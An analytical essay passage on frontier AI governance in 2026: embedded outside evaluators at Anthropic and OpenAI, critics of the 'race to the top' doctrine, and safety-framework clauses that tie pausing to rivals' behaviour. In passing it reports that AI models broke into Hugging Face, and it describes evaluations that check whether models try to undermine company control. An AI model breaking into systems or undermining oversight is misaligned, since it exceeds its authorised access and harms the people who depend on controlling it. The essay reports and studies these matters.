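In September 2026 Anthropic adopted a more intrusive practice that no rival had agreed to match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training process as well as its finished models. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, so he evidently did not want to rely on example alone.

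Altman responded on 12 September, the weekend the essay appeared, by pledging that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic and other companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The signers promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That promise is weaker than Altman's, because an outside auditor can work without employee-level access.

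Anthropic began giving the nonprofit METR access about a month after making its pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI took about two months. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, METR among them. The program covers chosen topics for limited periods:

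- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning limited to what the agreed questions require.
- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests on site for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
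- **METR** is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- **Goodfire** is examining the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. For example, Apollo's staff cannot publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The staff may report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

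Anthropic's broader access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions fit its old policy of not spreading ideas that make AI more capable, and also protect a commercial lead. METR had the right to disclose them, so readers at least know they cannot fully check the reasoning.

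No law required OpenAI to admit evaluators, and the speed of Altman's reply suggests that Anthropic's example prompted the pledge. But OpenAI was also under pressure because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July and the Senate was investigating, and it had worked with both METR and Apollo before. When OpenAI announced the November program, it presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Most likely, Anthropic's example led OpenAI to make a promise within days, and OpenAI followed with a narrower program once it had a government-backed agreement to satisfy.

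This is still better evidence for the doctrine than the safety frameworks are. A direct competitor publicly accepted an inconvenient practice soon after Anthropic committed to it alone, and let outsiders look at unreleased models. However, admitting evaluators does not in itself delay a model, so the case provides little evidence about whether rivals would copy a commercially damaging pause.

### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

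In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates objected that it would override parts of state law and make it hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In a defense reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out how to write its newer ideas on pacing into law. He promised to revise the wording on state powers.

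Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, answered on 19 October that Anthropic was still avoiding the central issue. He listed nine actions from the past year that made Anthropic look like a company in a race. Mowshowitz summarizes the list and Amodei's reply of 21 October.

| What Calvin listed | What Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip design team | Ordinary business, begun before his call for pacing |
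| Deals for $500 billion of computing | Same |
| Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | Same |
| Massive use of computing to speed up AI research | Same |
| A new scaling policy without the promise to slow or stop alone | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A second, weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Same |
| A letter to Congress blaming Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
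| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Same |
| The draft bill | Same |

Amodei accepted that some of these were mistakes and took responsibility for them, but he disagreed that they showed a company abandoning its principles. He argued that much of what Calvin criticized followed from a strategy of influencing the industry as a leading developer, and that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweighed Calvin's list.

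His answer on ordinary business is only partly convincing. The chip team and the computing deals may predate his call for a slower pace, but they will speed Anthropic up for years afterward. A company that expected to slow down might still want them to serve customers or run safety research, but $500 billion is a lot to spend on computing if it doesn't plan to train much larger models.

Amodei's own nine decisions included the delay of Mythos and strict safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic had also refused to sell to companies controlled from China, supported limits on chip exports, and clashed with the Pentagon. The other four were its work on SB 53 and other state laws, an essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its long reports on risk, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

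Only some of these are restraint in the sense that matters for race models. Anthropic held back a new model when it delayed Mythos, and its biological safeguards and refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies limited who could use its models or for what. Supporting a law or publishing a report can use up money and political goodwill, but it doesn't leave a gap in the market for rivals to fill.

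The most direct claim of exploitation in either list concerns the biological safeguards. According to Constantin, Amodei said the safeguards were strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against Anthropic. If so, some competitors responded to a precaution by advertising that they didn't take it, which is the opposite of a race to the top. Amodei has an interest in showing that the safeguards cost Anthropic business, and he did not say how many customers left.

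A sacrifice by Anthropic supports the race-to-the-top doctrine only if rivals follow it. OpenAI made organizations register before using its strongest cyber models, much as Anthropic did. But Mowshowitz says OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to support them. Amodei's list is therefore better evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for its principles than that others follow its example.

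### Critics of the doctrine

Mowshowitz objects that while Anthropic's safety practices may push other companies to take better precautions, its models also push them to race to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence, so he thinks the better precautions don't justify the faster race. Amodei concedes that a company can also influence others from second place, so Anthropic could keep much of the benefit without trying to lead.

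The bargain is bad if the extra speed adds more risk than Anthropic's example removes, and nobody has measured either effect. Suppose the risk of disaster would be 20% without Anthropic, and its example lowers this by a quarter, to 15%. If the extra speed then raises the remaining risk by a third, the risk is back at 20% and Anthropic has achieved nothing. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risk very small, which implies that spreading good practices has a large benefit. Mowshowitz thinks the present kind of good practices will not be enough, which implies that spreading them would do little to offset the risk from acceleration.

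His point about second place is hard to answer without knowing how much influence a company loses when it falls behind. Two cases from Anthropic's history offer some evidence. In September 2023, Anthropic was well behind OpenAI commercially when it published its framework, and OpenAI followed within three months. In 2026, Anthropic was near or at the front when it made its promise on evaluators, and OpenAI responded within days but delivered less than Anthropic had. These cases can't settle the question, but they give no obvious sign that a company must be first to have influence.

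Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Anthropic's leaders do not act on their stated beliefs. They acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and justify building them by arguing that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely. Soares isn't sure what is right in that position, but he thinks anyone who takes on such a project has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary.

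Soares cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned instead to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. The day before Soares posted his criticism, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) similarly charged that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

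Amodei's essay of 30 November, published 11 days after Soares's post, answers part of this. In it, he asks Congress for speed limits on AI that improves itself and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic delayed its pretraining at the same time. These steps are real attempts to change the circumstances, but Soares can fairly reply that they came late, and that only weeks earlier Anthropic had been offering Congress a bill without limits on pace.

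Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the leading company should not decide how fast everyone goes. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

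Karpf is particularly skeptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them will eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on industry money. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

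The companies have tried to address some of this. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and OpenAI's terms include disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period. Neither company's measures give evaluators the power to stop anything. Karpf's view that only government can make monitoring work is also closer to Amodei's than it looks, because Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators. They differ mainly over how much the leading company should shape the rules, and the draft bill gives Karpf good reason to worry about that.

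Zarkesh adds that the doctrine can make cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying it does not trust others to lead, so its case for accelerating weakens as its opinion of its competitors improves. He believes this gives staff a reason to keep a low opinion of OpenAI and makes them slow to notice when a rival does something worth copying.

Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's publication in November of its models' scores for predicting text. Frontier companies normally guard these scores because they reveal how fast their models are improving. OpenAI released them with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch". He acknowledges that OpenAI may favor a limit based on these scores out of self-interest. But Anthropic, which believes in leading by example, should recognize the move because it made the same kind of offer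 in September, when it pledged to admit evaluators before any rival had agreed to.

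## Safety policies that make restraint depend on rivals

The race to the top relies on rivals following a good example. Anthropic and OpenAI have also set out what they may do if rivals don't, in safety frameworks first published in 2023. These clauses are evidence of how much each company expects to lose by holding back alone, since a company that expected to lose nothing would have little reason to write one.

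### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. More capable models required stricter security and controls. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to give warning well before a model reached the dangerous level, so that training could stop in time.

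Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's whole safety policy as something "we are unilaterally adopting". When Anthropic judged how much danger a model added, it could take into account that risky information had become easier to find, but it could not count other companies' language models. Anthropic explained in a footnote that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

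Anthropic's policy had one exception. The company might loosen its rules, after consulting governments, in an emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to stop it. A competitor's weaker safeguards alone would not have met that standard.

### How the promise became conditional

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, but it had already added an exception in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the footnote containing the exception, which was still in the May 2025 version. In that version, Anthropic again promised to pause training if a model needed security that the company did not yet have. Under the footnote, though, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that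 its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

The 2026 rewrite went further. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry list, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a model for safety in two situations:

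- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

| Policy | If safeguards fall short | What a careless rival changes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | Consult governments |
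| OpenAI, April 2025 | Withhold release; protect "Critical" models during development too | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Confirm the facts, tell the public, stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Use interim protections or pause training | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, lobby for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Report the risk; delay only in the two situations above | No duty to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead | Board and trust approve if rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed |

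In race models, caution is also easiest in these two situations, when a developer has a long lead or its rivals are careful. The models predict the strongest pressure to skimp on safety in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which neither promise covers.

A single company can prevent the second promise from taking effect. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence that any given one is careful. If those chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance of obtaining that evidence for all four.

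Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) narrows this definition. If AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles keep overall progress steady, the speed-up does not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. But the change means AI could take over much of the work of building AI before the promises apply.

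After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. In the July version, Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. Outsiders can't hold the company to this statement of intent as they could to the 2023 wording.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models arrived before the studies were finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

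Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards later models would need. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it said that would defeat the purpose.

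The ambiguity of the tests has nothing to do with rivals. The security problem looks technical too, but a developer without competitors could wait until good enough security existed. Waiting is a problem mainly because rivals would keep going. Anthropic acknowledged the role of competition more directly in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

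The old promise had not yet been hard for Anthropic to keep. The company reported that it had put its third level of safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But stricter requirements were getting closer. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. A critic could say that the company dropped its promise just before it became hard to keep. Anthropic's defense is that changing a rule openly is more honest than keeping it and breaking it later.

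Some people thought the promise could not be changed that way. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant said Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Another recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said it was bound to do so, and had contrasted the policy with vaguer talk about not advancing the frontier. The 2023 text allowed the board to amend the policy, so Anthropic could change it without breaching its terms. But if employees presented it as binding, people had good reason to feel misled.

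### Clauses at other companies

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a type of danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

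OpenAI added this clause six months after Anthropic's footnote. If Anthropic's example helped safety frameworks spread, it may also have helped spread exceptions to them, though there is no evidence that OpenAI copied this one.

Under OpenAI's framework, when safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. This less conspicuous passage may matter more, because a rival's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI formally using the clause or telling the public.

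Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made a similar reservation. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's framework of the same month has a comparable effect without a clause about rivals. Meta reserved its highest risk rating for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model would not qualify if a competitor's model could already enable the same catastrophe.

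Measuring a new model's risk against whatever is already available can let risk build up unnoticed. If each new model makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the last one, no single release looks alarming, but ten in a row raise the chance of success by 63%. A fixed baseline avoids this. In 2025 Anthropic compared the help its models could give weapon-makers with what was online in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical threats.

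OpenAI wrote that second framework to comply with Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it. Under the second framework's rules for accepting risk, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is too high, and the rules make no exception for what rivals have done. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI's legal commitment is firmer on this point than its voluntary one, although OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable.

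### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

Critics objected when OpenAI published its clause (Fortune, 2025). The worry is that if every company is allowed to lower its safeguards to just above those of its most careless rival, that rival effectively sets the standard for all of them. If the rival cuts its safeguards again, the others may follow.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it would change its safety requirements in response to a rival only if doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This is reasonable when the danger is misuse and the models are about equally capable, because a criminal who can download a rival's unprotected model gains little if OpenAI leaves its own unprotected too.

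The risk that rivals already create is a poor justification for relaxing safeguards when each company adds its own danger, for example by training models with weak security. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. Each can point out that the other four already create a 7.8% risk, and that its own model raises this only to 9.6%. But if all five rely on this argument, the full 9.6% risk remains.

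Anthropic tries to limit this kind of reasoning. If it relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to promote regulation. Anthropic can still act on the argument, though these rules make it visible.

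Anthropic also argues that promising to pause unilaterally could backfire. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic and its critics fear the same outcome but disagree about whether one company's firm promise makes it more or less likely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In Askell and colleagues' model, a loss of trust among developers makes restraint less likely.

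### Whether anyone has used a clause

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked its clause. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", and it repeated this in July.

OpenAI's largest decision under its framework went the other way, toward stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it two weeks before the announcement, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's decision to keep or drop the clause about rivals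 will show how it now sees the danger of being undercut.

The August release of GLM-5.3's weights, with weak safeguards, was close to the situation these clauses describe. OpenAI and Anthropic could at least have argued that it made protecting their own models less useful, but both kept vetting the users of their strongest cyber tools.

### Offers to slow down together

A joint slowdown would remove the main reason for these clauses, because no company would gain on another. When Altman raised the idea with staff in September 2026, he acknowledged that competitors might refuse, according to Siddiqui. He had discussed the pace of development with White House officials that summer. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also supported voluntary pauses until the industry had common safety standards.

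Amodei published a three-step plan the same week. The first step was embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide time without companies losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead.

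Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, both responded favorably, according to Karpf. But a favorable response is easy to give, and there is no sign that Musk made a commitment like Altman's pledge to admit evaluators.

Competition law is one obstacle to agreements among rivals to delay products, because such agreements resemble cartels and a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, or a regulator could impose the same limits on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

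Instead of making an agreement, companies can also each publish a conditional policy, as Anthropic has done. But if two companies each promise to be careful once the other has shown that it is, neither has to go first, and the promises have no effect until one company visibly holds back on its own.

The other obstacle is verification. A company can see a rival launch a product, but not whether the rival has stopped training. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to checking any agreement. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the first group Anthropic admitted, is not truly independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Verification between countries would be harder, because governments would have to let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable technology.

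OpenAI's policy is more cautious than Anthropic's when information about rivals is poor. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before lowering its safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful, and without that evidence it is free to continue. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment.

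### Why a weaker promise does not prove exploitation

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy partly supports the prediction that competition makes developers abandon restraint. The company dropped its clearest promise to stop even if rivals continued, and named competition as one of the reasons.

However, promising to hold back is different from holding back. After Anthropic dropped the promise, it kept its Mythos models from the public for months and postponed its next pretraining run, although it presented both decisions as voluntary. Predicting its behavior in 2026 from the policy change would have underestimated its restraint. Predicting behavior from a strict promise can also overestimate restraint, since a company can keep such a promise for years if its models never come close to triggering it.

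Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is even weaker evidence that rivals exploited restraint. Exploitation would have required Anthropic to hold back under the old policy and lose customers or technical ground to a competitor as a result. Anthropic cited no such loss, and by its own account the situation that worried it had not occurred. It changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do. Race models may describe that expectation correctly, but a company that believes them can abandon a promise before any rival has had a pause to exploit.
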